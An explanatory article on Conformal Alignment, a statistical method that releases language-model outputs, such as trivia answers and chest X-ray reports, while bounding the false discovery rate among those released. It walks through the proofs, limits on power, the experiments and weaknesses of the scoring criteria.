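# Conformal Alignment: selecting foundation-model outputs with a bound on the share that fail a chosen criterion

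## What does Conformal Alignment guarantee?

Conformal Alignment is a statistical procedure for deciding which outputs of an AI model people can use as they are and which need an expert. Suppose a hospital has a model that drafts reports from chest X-rays, and it drafts reports for several hundred scans. Some drafts match what a radiologist would have written. Others contain errors, such as describing an enlarged heart when the heart is a normal size. The hospital can't tell which drafts are good until a radiologist reads the scans, and it was using the model to reduce that work. The procedure releases some of the drafts to the treating doctors, sends the rest to a radiologist, and limits the expected share of bad drafts among those released.

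Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) proposed the procedure in *Conformal Alignment*, which they presented at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. "Alignment" here means that a single output has a property the user chooses, such as a report agreeing with the expert's report or an answer matching the answer key. In most writing on AI safety, the word refers to whether a system's goals agree with those of the people it serves. The procedure doesn't inspect or change the model's goals.

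### The setup and the error rate

The foundation model, a large pre-trained model used for many tasks, is a fixed function f that takes a prompt X (the scan) and returns an output f(X) (the draft). A reference E is the information needed to judge the output, such as a radiologist's own report on the same scan. Comparing f(X) with E gives a numerical alignment score A, and the output meets the alignment criterion when A exceeds a cutoff c that the user fixed beforehand. If the comparison is yes or no, A is 1 or 0 and c is 0.

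The user needs two collections of cases. The reference set holds n prompts with their references, so the user can compute A for each case. The test batch holds m new prompts without references, so A is unknown. The user trains an alignment predictor g on one part of the reference set. This small model estimates, without the reference, how likely an output is to pass. The user then uses the other part, the calibration set, to decide how high the predicted score must be for release. The procedure selects a set S of outputs from the test batch, without rewriting any, and abstains on the rest. In the hospital, a radiologist takes over the cases on which it abstains.

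The guarantee mainly requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. This holds when all the cases are drawn independently from one population, or when the calibration cases are drawn at random without replacement from a finite pool. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of f or g or on the shape of the data distribution, though a poor predictor shrinks the selected set.

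For one batch, the false discovery proportion is the share of selected outputs that fail:

FDP = (number of selected outputs with A ≤ c) / max(number of selected outputs, 1)

The maximum in the denominator makes the FDP zero when the procedure selects nothing. The false discovery rate is its expected value over repeated draws of the data, and the guarantee is that this value stays at or below a target level α that the user fixed in advance:

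FDR = E[FDP] ≤ α

Suppose α = 0.05. If the hospital repeated the whole procedure many times, each time with fresh reference scans and a fresh batch, the share of released drafts that fail the criterion would average at most 5%. A night with 4 bad drafts among 80 released has an FDP of 0.05. A night with 12 bad drafts among 80 is still compatible with the guarantee, as long as the FDP is low enough on other nights to keep the average at or below 5%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that methods of this family control an average over the randomness in the data. The 5% also doesn't apply to each draft separately. With a sensible predictor, a draft that barely cleared the threshold is more likely to be bad than one far above it.

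An empty selection meets any target, so one also wants to know how much of the good output gets through. This is the power:

Power = E[(number of selected outputs with A > c) / max(number of outputs with A > c, 1)]

Gui and colleagues calculate power by dividing by the number of acceptable outputs rather than the size of the batch, because a weak model produces few outputs that ought to be released, and this isn't a fault of the selection rule. They treat the bound on the FDR as strict and try to improve power within it, because releasing a bad report in medicine can be a grave error. The base failure rate μ is the share of all the model's outputs that fail the criterion before any selection. If μ is below α, the user could release everything and still meet the target.

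### Coverage over all cases and error among the selected

Conformal prediction, an older family of methods, offers a guarantee that looks similar. For each new case, it returns a set of possible outcomes that contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, a property called coverage. With a yes-or-no outcome, the set is {pass}, {fail}, {pass, fail} or empty. Coverage is an average over all drafts, not just the released ones, so releasing every draft whose set is {pass} at 95% coverage doesn't ensure that at most 5% of the released drafts are bad.

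The recipe fails because the 95% is an average over all cases. A set that contains both outcomes is always correct, so it counts as a success even though it gives the user no information. The errors may therefore be concentrated in the few cases where the set contains only one outcome, which are the cases the user selects.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows how often selections based on conformal prediction sets can be wrong. Jin and Candès used 41,127 compounds with known activity against an HIV target, of which only about 3% are active. They trained a small neural network to predict activity, built conformal prediction sets around it, and selected every compound whose set contained only "active". At 90% coverage, the sets missed the true label for almost exactly 10% of all compounds, but about 80% of the selected compounds were inactive. At 99%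 coverage, over 35% of the selected compounds were still inactive.

In practice, the prediction sets contained either "active" alone or both outcomes, so every miss was an inactive compound marked as active. Out of 1,000 compounds, only about 30 are active, while 90% coverage allows about 100 misses. Even if the method found all 30, roughly 100 of its 130 discoveries would be false. At 99% coverage there are about 10 misses, which would make up a quarter of the discoveries if the method found every active compound, and more if it overlooked some. The HIV data are an extreme case, with about thirty failures for every success, and the problem would be smaller for a model whose outputs mostly pass. But raising the coverage level is not a dependable fix, because the level needed depends on how rare the good cases are and how well the predictor finds them.

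A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of test cases, which limits the chance of even one false selection. It is valid but finds very little. Jin and Candès instead controlled the FDR directly, with a method they called conformal selection in later work. At a target of 10%, the realized rate on the HIV data was 9.6%, and the method picked on average 26.5 of about 8,000 compounds, finding 8% of the active ones. At a target of 50%, it picked 240 and found 41% of the active ones. These yields are modest, but the error among the selected compounds was what the user had asked for.

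### Two earlier promises for language models

Researchers had applied conformal methods to language models before 2024, but with a different form of guarantee. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) sample answers from the model one at a time. They drop a sample if its estimated quality is low or if it is too similar to an earlier one, and stop once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. They use calibration data to set the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence so that the final set contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets. They tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions from TriviaQA.

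Somebody still has to pick the acceptable answer out of the set. Gui and colleagues ran the method on TriviaQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta, and examined the sets a user would receive. More than 40% of the sets held four or more distinct answers, and for nearly 30% of the questions, acceptable answers made up less than a fifth of the set. In one example, the question asks for the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, and the set contains the right answer, "chicken ranch", and three variants of "Miss Mona's". The example supports their complaint, but it also suggests that the count of distinct answers overstates the problem, because the user there has to choose between two rival answers rather than four. Quach and colleagues had also seen part of the problem and added a second procedure that marks individual sentences as probably correct.

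Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single, shortened answer. Their procedure splits the answer into separate claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that all the remaining claims are correct with probability at least 1 − α. On short biographies written by GPT-4, the procedure kept about half of the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On mathematics problems, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points while removing only a tenth of the claims. The tests used only 50 prompts from each dataset. Mohri and Hashimoto concede that the answer may not be useful, since a strict threshold can leave it uninformative or even empty.

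Deleting claims also causes problems when the parts of an answer depend on one another. A proof may become invalid if a step is removed, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution that the model's outputs are drawn from instead of filtering the outputs afterward.

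The best guarantee depends on how the output will be used. A set of candidates suits a reader who can recognize the right answer and mainly worries that it is missing. Claim deletion suits a service that must return something for every prompt, where a partial biography is more useful than none. It seems a poor fit for X-ray reports, because if a report doesn't mention fluid in the lungs, the doctor can't tell whether the lungs are clear or the sentence was deleted. Selection keeps each released output whole and ready for use, but someone must handle the rest. If no radiologist is available to write the remaining reports, some patients will get none.

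### False discovery rate and selective risk

The idea of a model that declines to answer is much older than any of this. Work on selective prediction, which studies when a model should abstain, usually measures error by the selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the expected loss on accepted cases divided by the probability of accepting a case. For a batch of outputs the corresponding quantity is a ratio of two expectations:

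Selective risk = E[number of selected outputs that fail] / E[number of selected outputs]

Statisticians call this ratio the marginal FDR. The FDR is the expectation of a ratio, and the two can differ greatly. If the hospital releases a single bad draft on half of all nights and 99 good drafts on the other half, the selective risk is 1% but the FDR is 50%. The FDR can also be the lower of the two. If the hospital releases one good draft on each of 99 nights and 100 bad ones on the hundredth, the FDR is 1%, although about half of all released drafts are bad. A hospital that counts bad reports over a whole year would have reason to prefer the selective risk.

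Gui and colleagues still chose the FDR, for three reasons. One comes from Benjamini and Hochberg, who introduced the FDR in 1995. If every output is bad, any rule that ever selects something has a selective risk of exactly 1, so no such rule can meet a target below 1. The FDR then equals the chance of selecting anything, which a cautious rule can keep small. They also cite the statistician John Storey's point that a ratio of expectations, such as selective risk, does not control how failures and selections vary together. This is the problem on the hospital's one-draft nights.

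Their remaining, practical objection is that Geifman and El-Yaniv's method might be more cautious than it needs to be, because it searches through a series of thresholds and divides the permitted chance of failure among the steps (a union bound). This objection is weaker than the other two. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 5% with 99.9% confidence and measured 4.86% on fresh images, so with about 5,000 labelled cases the search made the result only slightly more cautious. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is also stronger in one respect, because it holds with high probability over the calibration data and not only on average.

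The choice between the two measures matters less for large batches. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, note that the measures are then close, and that the selective risk is hard to control in finite samples without assumptions about the model. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the ratio's random denominator, but still aims to control the ratio. Bai and Jin extend FDR control from pass-or-fail criteria to graded ones, so that a radiology report could count as slightly or badly wrong depending on how much it differs from the expert's.

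### What the 2024 paper added

The statistical core of Conformal Alignment comes from an earlier method, conformal selection. Gui and colleagues call their method an instantiation of it in their conference slides. To prove the FDR bound, they rewrite their p-value, the rank-based number used to select outputs, in the form Jin and Candès had used, and then apply the earlier theorem. *ACS* (2025), a later extension of conformal selection, states the inherited guarantee in terms that also fit the X-ray reports. If calibration and test data are exchangeable, the expected fraction of selected cases without the desired property stays at or below a chosen level.

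Gui and colleagues say they contributed an argument that FDR control is a sensible goal for language models, a way to state the problem so that conformal selection applies, and a working pipeline. Conformal selection had been used in hiring and drug discovery, where the outcome is a number or a yes or no, such as a binding strength or a job offer. A radiology report is text, so they score it against a reference to get a number, then train a predictor of that score, as conformal selection requires. They found that a predictor as simple as logistic regression, given common but uncalibrated measures of the model's uncertainty, was often enough to pick out reliable outputs.

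## How does the procedure select outputs, and why does the bound hold?

The procedure judges a new output by how often bad outputs in the calibration set received an equally high predicted score. The algorithm of Gui and colleagues comes down to six steps:

1. Compute the alignment score A of every reference case.
2. Split the reference set at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the alignment predictor g on the training set.
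4. Use g to compute a predicted score Â for every calibration case and every test case.
5. Compute a conformal p-value for each test case j, where n is now the number of calibration cases and Â_j is the predicted score of case j:

   p_j = (1 + number of calibration cases with A ≤ c and Â ≥ Â_j) / (n + 1)

6. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the m p-values at the target level α, and release the outputs it selects.

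If a new X-ray report has a predicted score of 0.9, its p-value depends on how many calibration reports scored 0.9 or more and still failed the criterion. The fewer there were, the smaller the p-value and the stronger the evidence that the new report meets the criterion. The 1 in the numerator counts the new report as one more failure, so the p-value is never zero.

A fixed threshold for the p-values would fail for the same reason as a fixed coverage level. At a threshold of 0.05, the hospital could release up to 25 bad drafts on average from a batch of 500, whether it releases 400 drafts in total or 50. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a rule whose threshold depends on the number of selections. The rule sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the k-th one the limit αk/m. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value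 is within its limit, and selects the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and 10 test cases, and α is 0.2. The limit for the k-th p-value is then 0.02k.

| k | p-value | Limit | Estimated FDR if k outputs are released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
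| 6 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure selects the outputs with the five smallest p-values. The smallest, 0.03, exceeds its limit of 0.02, but the procedure still selects that output because the cutoff depends only on the last p-value within its limit.

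### The same rule as a cutoff on the predicted score

A higher predicted score never gives a larger p-value, so the selected outputs are always the ones with the highest predicted scores. Gui and colleagues show that the procedure is equivalent to a cutoff on Â. The cutoff is the lowest value t at which an estimate of the FDR is at most α:

Estimated FDR(t) = [m / (n + 1)] × (1 + number of calibration cases with A ≤ c and Â ≥ t) / (number of test cases with Â ≥ t)

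The calibration set shows what share of all outputs fail but still score above the cutoff. Multiplying that share by m gives the expected number of failing outputs above the cutoff in the test batch, and dividing this by the number of test outputs above the cutoff estimates the share of those that fail. In the example, eight failing calibration outputs scored at least as high as the fifth test output, so the estimate is (10/100) × 9/5 = 0.18. Fourteen scored at least as high as the sixth, so releasing it too would raise the estimate to (10/100) × 15/6 = 0.25, above the target.

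The cutoff depends on all the drafts in the batch, so the same draft, with the same predicted score, could pass on one night and go to a radiologist on another.

### Why the p-value is valid for one output

The hypothesis under test is "this output fails". In a textbook test, the hypothesis is a fixed claim, such as that a drug has no effect, and if the claim is true, the p-value is at most t with probability at most t. Here the hypothesis is itself random, because it is true for some draws of the test case and false for others. Jin and Candès therefore use a weaker property:

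P(p_j ≤ t and output j fails) ≤ t

Suppose half of all outputs fail and the calibration set is large. The p-values of failing outputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, because the denominator also counts the calibration outputs that pass. A failing output therefore has a 10% chance of a p-value of at most 0.05, twice the 5% allowed by the standard definition of a p-value. Since half of outputs fail, the chance that an output both fails and has such a p-value is 5%.

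The proof for a single output starts by ranking the n calibration cases and test case j together, with failing outputs first, from highest predicted score to lowest, and passing outputs after them. Because the cases are exchangeable, the test case is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. If it fails, its rank is one plus the number of failing calibration cases that outscore it, which equals (n + 1)p_j. So an output that fails with p_j ≤ t must rank in the first t(n + 1), which happens with probability at most t. With 99 calibration cases and t = 0.05, such an output must rank in the first five of 100.

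### From one output to a whole batch

The hospital cares about the selected drafts, which are not typical. Jin and Ren (2024) point out in *Confidence on the Focal* that a test case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases once a rule has used the data to select it. The p-values also depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If that set contains few high-scoring failures, all the p-values tend to be too small.

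The basic guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes independent p-values. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that conformal p-values are dependent in this way. That proof treats the hypotheses as fixed, but Jin and Candès extended the result to random hypotheses when the draws are independent. For exchangeable data they gave a separate leave-one-out argument, which Conformal Alignment needs.

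The argument splits the FDR into one contribution per test case. If the procedure selects R outputs and case j is among them but fails the criterion, case j adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Otherwise it adds nothing. The aim is to show that each case adds at most α/m on average.

Suppose case j fails and the procedure selects it. Pool j with the n calibration cases, and recompute the p-value of every other test case as the number of failing pool members that score at least as high, divided by n + 1. If a test case scores below j, its p-value stays the same, because j now counts as a failure and replaces the 1 in the original numerator. If a test case scores above j, its p-value drops slightly, but the procedure had already selected that case. The selection therefore stays the same, and setting the p-value of j to zero doesn't change it either, since j was already selected.

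We can now compute R from the pool and the other test cases without knowing which pool member is the test case. Every member is equally likely to be the test case because the cases are exchangeable. The chance that case j fails and has a p-value within the threshold αR/m is therefore at most αR/m. When this happens, the case adds 1/R to the share of selected outputs that fail, so its average contribution is at most (αR/m) × (1/R) = α/m. Summing over the m test cases gives a bound of α. In the worked example, each of the ten outputs contributes at most 0.02, so the total is at most 0.2.

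### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 3.1 of Gui and colleagues states that FDR ≤ α for any α between 0 and 1, under three conditions:

- Each test case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the other test cases.
- No two predicted scores are equal.
- The predictor g is bounded, meaning that its scores stay within some finite range.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. A user can break ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) shows that for independent draws from one population, the bound holds without the noise if ties count against the test output, as they do in the formula above. Boundedness is a technical convenience for the proof, which moves the passing outputs behind the failing ones by adding a constant larger than the spread of the scores. Probabilities are already bounded, and a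 user can map any other score to a finite range without changing the order, which is all the p-values depend on.

The setup also requires the user to train g and choose the cutoff c without the calibration data. A predictor trained on the calibration cases would tend to give their failures unusually low scores, which would make the p-values of new outputs too small. Jin and Candès similarly warn against setting c after looking at the calibration scores. The definition of failure would then depend on the calibration cases but not on the test cases, so the two groups would no longer be interchangeable.

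The proof does not assume that g is accurate, so the bound holds even for a poor predictor. Suppose the predicted scores are pure noise and half of all outputs fail. Whenever the procedure selects anything, half of the selected outputs fail on average. An empty selection counts as zero, so the FDR is half the probability of a non-empty selection. At α = 0.05, the procedure can therefore select something in at most one batch out of ten on average.

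### What determines the power

With many independent calibration and test cases, the estimated FDR settles down to the true share of failures above each cutoff. Apart from a technical condition, the procedure then uses the lowest cutoff at which that share is at most α:

t* = smallest t such that P(A ≤ c | Â ≥ t) ≤ α

The power approaches P(Â ≥ t* | A > c), the share of acceptable outputs that score above the cutoff. This limit depends on how well g separates good outputs from bad ones and on the base failure rate μ. At α = 0.05 and μ = 0.5, an acceptable output must be at least 19 times as likely as a failing one to score above the cutoff. At μ = 0.25, a ratio of about 6.3 is enough. A foundation model that fails less often therefore makes selection easier, even if the predictor is no better at separating good outputs from bad ones.

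The best predictor ranks outputs by their probability of meeting the criterion. Jin and Candès derive this from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on the most powerful test at a given error rate. At α = 0.05, an output with a 1% chance of failing can be released along with one that has a 9% chance, because the two average 5%. Releasing the safest outputs first, until the average chance of failing reaches α, therefore releases as many good outputs as possible. The last outputs released may have a chance of failing above α. Only the order of the predicted scores matters, so they do not have to be accurate as probabilities.

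A score that places passing outputs behind failing ones, which Jin and Candès call a clipped score, helps to use up this budget. On 30,060 pairs of drugs and protein targets, they compared it with a plainer score, the outcome minus its prediction. The clipped score brought the FDR very close to the target, while the plainer one left it much lower and found fewer strong binders. Qin, Liu and colleagues argue in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) that conformal p-values lose power in general because they replace the unknown outcome with the cutoff c. This criticism is fair for the plainer score but matters little for the clipped one, because making that replacement for a failing output doesn't change its place in the line. Qin and colleagues find that their alternative performs comparably to the clipped score in simple models where the noise is the same for every case.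 Their method's FDR guarantee holds only in large samples and with a correctly specified model.

The denominator n + 1 also affects how many outputs are selected. Jin and Candès describe another version that calibrates on the failing cases alone and divides by their number plus one. Suppose 49 of the 99 calibration outputs in the worked example fail. Every p-value would double and none would meet its limit, so this version would select nothing, while the standard one selects five outputs. The difference is small when almost everything fails, as in the HIV data, where the failures-only version picked 24.8 compounds on average at a 10% target, against 26.5 for the standard one. The failures-only version has the advantage that it doesn't need the calibration and test cases to have the same failure rate.

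### The smallest possible selection

Gui and colleagues note that using more of the reference set for training lowers the resolution of the p-values. How much this matters can be derived from the algorithm. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an output gets if it outscores every failing calibration case. To select k outputs, Benjamini-Hochberg needs p-values of at most αk/m. Any non-empty selection must therefore satisfy

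k ≥ m / [α(n + 1)]

At α = 0.05, the procedure selects either nothing or at least a minimum share of the batch, which is the same for any batch size. The minimum is about 65% with 30 calibration cases, 13% with 150 and 3% with 600, the calibration sizes when a user keeps back 30% of a reference set of 100, 500 or 2,000 cases. For a batch of 500, these minimums are 323, 67 and 17 outputs. With 30 calibration cases, an output can't be selected if even one failing case outscores it, because its p-value is then at least 2/31, which is above 0.05. So at least 323 of the 500 outputs would have to outscore every failing calibration case for the procedure to select any. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the procedure can't select anything at this α.

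The FDR bound holds throughout, but power can fall sharply. Suppose only about 20 of the 500 drafts are acceptable and there are 150 calibration cases. Any selection then contains at least 67 drafts, so at least 70% of the selected drafts are bad. To keep the average share of bad drafts at 5%, the procedure can make a selection in only about 7% of batches, however good the predictor is. Choi proves a bound of this kind for the failures-only version.

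Malekpouri and Lotfi (2026) encountered this limit in real data in *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design*. Guide RNAs direct a gene-editing enzyme to its target, and they wanted to select guides that cause few cuts elsewhere in the genome. The public dataset they used has only ten validated guides, and the procedure selected nothing in at least 96.7% of their random splits. They calculate that selecting a single guide from a pool of 2,000, with the bound set at 10%, would take 19,999 calibration guides.

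That figure applies when a user wants to find one good case in a large pool. The user needs far fewer examples when a language model's answers are mostly right. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, study calibration on failures alone and find that good power requires roughly m/(αk) failing examples, where m is the number of outputs tested and k is the number of good ones that a method with perfect knowledge of the failing scores would detect. For 500 outputs at α = 0.05, that is about 500 failing examples if 20 good outputs are detectable, and about 50 if 200 are.

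Randomization can remove the lower limit on the p-values by replacing each one with a random number between it and the next lower possible value, as Jin and Candès do in their main version of conformal selection. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that independent random draws preserve FDR control when the calibration cases represent the failing population, and that they can produce selections where the ordinary p-values allow none. They also show that giving the smallest draws to the outputs with the best scores can push the FDR above α. Independent draws don't remove the uncertainty of a small calibration set, and Deng and Fu conclude that randomization doesn't generally substitute for more calibration cases.

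## How well did it work on answers and radiology reports?

The FDR bound holds for any predictor, so experiments mainly measure how many good outputs the procedure can release. Gui and colleagues tested the procedure on question answering and chest X-ray reports.

### The question-answering tests

The question-answering experiments used 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 questions about given passages of text from CoQA. Two open models from Meta, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, each wrote 20 answers to every question. Only the first answer could be released, and the others were used to measure how consistently the model answered. An answer met the criterion if it scored at least 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer using the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

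Each run used a test batch of 500 questions and a reference set of 100, 500 or 2,000. Gui and colleagues used 20% of the reference set to tune the features, 50% to train the predictor and 30% for calibration. They averaged the results over 500 runs at target levels from 0.05 to 0.95.

The main predictor was a logistic regression, which used three groups of features:

- The model's own estimate that its answer is right. The prompt shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true or false, and the feature is the probability the model gives to "true".
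- Uncertainty about the question. These features are the average word overlap among the 20 answers, the number of distinct meanings among them, and the semantic entropy, which is high when the answers are spread over many meanings. A separate language model, trained to recognize when one sentence implies or contradicts another, groups the answers by meaning.
- Confidence in the answer. These features treat the 20 answers as a network in which similar answers have strong links, and measure how tightly the network holds together and how far answers lie from its center. One version defines similarity by shared words (the Jaccard measure), and two others use the model that detects implication and contradiction.

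The average FDR stayed at or below the target on both datasets with every type of predictor. The theorem predicts this, because each run drew its reference and test questions at random from the same pool. Power differed greatly between the two models. On TriviaQA at α = 0.05, the procedure released up to about half of LLaMA-2's acceptable answers and almost none of OPT's.

Gui and colleagues compared Conformal Alignment with a shortcut that releases an answer whenever the model's own confidence in it is at least 1 − α (95% at α = 0.05). With the shortcut, the share of released answers that were bad exceeded the target, and on CoQA this happened at every α they tried. The shortcut also found fewer good answers than Conformal Alignment. Both models were overconfident, LLaMA-2 apparently more so than OPT.

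A further experiment partly shows whether the shortcut, which uses no labelled cases, lacks only a properly calibrated cutoff. It trained the predictor on one feature at a time. With the model's own estimate as the only feature and a cutoff from the calibration set, the FDR stayed below the target. But for OPT, the procedure selected almost nothing at low targets, because the estimate did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

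The number of distinct meanings was also a weak feature. The best features measured agreement among the sampled answers by shared words, perhaps partly because the criterion also counts shared words and so would favor them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that changing the criterion can change how useful a feature looks. It scores features by AUROC, the chance that a feature ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Mistral-7B on one dataset, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own words, fell from 0.85 with ROUGE-L as the criterion to 0.58 when another language model judged correctness. For a Llama model on TriviaQA, it rose slightly instead, so ROUGE-L doesn't always make perplexity look more useful.

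Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred reference cases are enough for fairly high power. Going from 100 to 2,000 cases raised power slightly, mostly at low targets, and made the results steadier. With 100 cases, only 30 are left for calibration, so the p-values are too coarse for stable selection. They recommend using 20% of the reference set to tune the features, 30% to 50% to train the predictor, and the rest for calibration. With 2,000 cases, training on 10% or 70% of them reduced power only a little. The upper limit on the training share matters more for small sets. If a user trains on 70 of 100 cases and tunes on 20, the remaining 10 are too few to select anything at α = 0.05.

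### How much could any method have released?

Some of the difference between OPT and LLaMA-2 is unavoidable, because a model that fails more often has fewer good answers to release. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on the share of outputs that any method must withhold when the base failure rate μ is above the target α:

Abstention floor = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

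The best possible method would release every good output and add bad ones until they made up a share α of the selection. Good outputs are a share 1 − μ of the batch and must make up at least 1 − α of the selection, so the selection can be at most (1 − μ)/(1 − α) of the batch. The floor is the share of the batch left unselected at that maximum. Kotte derives this floor for the selective risk, which is close to the FDR in large batches.

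Each model's base failure rate, μ, is the level at which the FDR stops rising once α is high enough to release everything. It was about 0.5 for OPT and 0.25 for LLaMA-2. The next two percentages are calculated from these rates and aren't reported in the 2024 paper. For OPT at α = 0.05, at least about 47% of the answers had to be withheld, so a perfect ranking could have released up to about 53%. The procedure released almost none because the predictor ranked OPT's answers too poorly.

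For LLaMA-2, a perfect ranking could have released about 79% of the answers, and a power of 0.5 corresponds to half of that, about 39%. This doesn't prove that the predictor ranked LLaMA-2's answers better than OPT's, because the ranking has to meet a higher standard when half of all answers fail.

### The chest X-ray test

The X-ray test used part of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Gui and colleagues built the report-writing model by joining a vision transformer, which reads the image, to GPT-2, which writes the text. They fine-tuned it on 43,300 cases for about ten hours on one graphics processor. The model wrote ten reports for each scan, and again only the first was a candidate for release. The predictor used the same features as before, except for the model's own estimate, which wasn't available for this model.

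A generated report passed if it matched the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. A program called CheXbert assigned the labels from the text of each report, and each label counted as either "positive" or "not positive".

For radiology reports, the FDR again stayed at or below the target. Power was lower than in question answering, which Gui and colleagues attribute to the harder task and limited fine-tuning. They again judged 500 reference cases sufficient. Features based on shared words again worked best, while using the number of distinct meanings often resulted in no reports being selected when the target was low.

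Two of the paper's examples come from a run with a cutoff of 0.592. The procedure withheld one generated report, with a predicted score of 0.194, that described a substantially enlarged heart where the radiologist had found a normal one. It released another, with a score of 0.875, that correctly described clear lungs and a normal heart outline. The released report left out the mild degenerative changes in the spine that the radiologist had noted, but it still met the criterion.

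### Do the criteria measure what matters?

The guarantee limits failures as the criterion defines them, so it is useful only if the criterion separates good outputs from bad ones. Word overlap sometimes misclassifies outputs. For a TriviaQA question about the club where Sally Bowles works in the film *Cabaret*, LLaMA-2 answered "Kit Kat Klub", but the reference answer is "KitKat". The two share no whole word, so the answer failed the criterion. Its predicted score of 0.505 was above the cutoff of 0.388, so the method would release this correct answer and the evaluation would count it as an error.

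A wrong answer can also pass. If the reference were "the Battle of Hastings", the answer "the Battle of Waterloo" would match three of the four words and pass easily. The usual version of ROUGE-L also penalizes extra words, so when the reference is a single word, a correct answer fails if it has six or more words.

Human checks of ROUGE-L give mixed results. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three annotators judged each of 200 answers from Mistral-7B. ROUGE-L with the 0.3 cutoff had an agreement score of only 0.14 with them, compared with 0.72 for a language model used as a judge. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably agree with people more on ordinary answers. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds ROUGE-L appropriate for short answers and long ones much harder to score, but only one person did the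 checking, on 50 pairs of answers per dataset. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that agreement with people depends heavily on the cutoff. ROUGE-L is therefore defensible for TriviaQA's short answers but a poor choice for a chatbot that replies in full sentences.

A criterion that rejects correct answers also reduces the number of outputs released. Correct answers tend to have high predicted scores, so when the criterion wrongly fails them in the calibration set, they count as high-scoring failures and raise the cutoff. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, found a large effect of this kind with a related method. They used language models to judge whether answers were correct and accepted only the judges' more certain verdicts. On one dataset, at a target of 15%, the method accepted 56% of verdicts when another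 language model compared the answers with the references by meaning. It accepted none when the comparison used exact matching or word overlap instead.

The X-ray criterion has more serious problems. Because only 12 of the 14 labels have to match, a report that misses two findings can pass. A report that calls a scan normal when its only abnormality is a collapsed lung would also pass, because it would differ from the reference on just two labels, "no finding" and the one for a collapsed lung. The criterion also treats all findings as equally important. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human judgement, and suggest using labels from human evaluators instead.

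Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) tested a CheXbert criterion in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. Two radiologists graded 970 reports that MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, wrote for 97 MIMIC-CXR studies. They looked at the images and decided whether each of 12 categories was relevant to the patient and whether the report described it correctly. A report was acceptable if it was correct in every relevant category. This standard distinguishes a missed collapsed lung from an invented minor bone change, whereas CheXbert counts each as one error.

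By this standard, 39.4% of the reports were acceptable. Across studies, the CheXbert score's correlation with the radiologists' verdicts was −0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The best of the 14 automatic measures, GREEN, reached 0.70. GREEN counts clinically significant errors and discounts minor ones.

This study doesn't test the 12-of-14 rule directly, because its CheXbert score considers only positive findings, while the rule also gives credit when both reports lack a finding. The sample was also not random, since it included only the cases the radiologists had time to complete. Still, both criteria compare the same labels without weighing their importance, so the result is a strong reason to doubt that 95% agreement under CheXbert would mean that 95% of reports are clinically acceptable.

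Kontogeorgis and colleagues also calibrated answer sets with CheXbert and checked them against the radiologists' verdicts. With a target of 70%, between 67% and 76% of the sets contained an acceptable report. Each set held about five to ten reports, any of which could be the acceptable one, so the result is less reassuring for a single released report.

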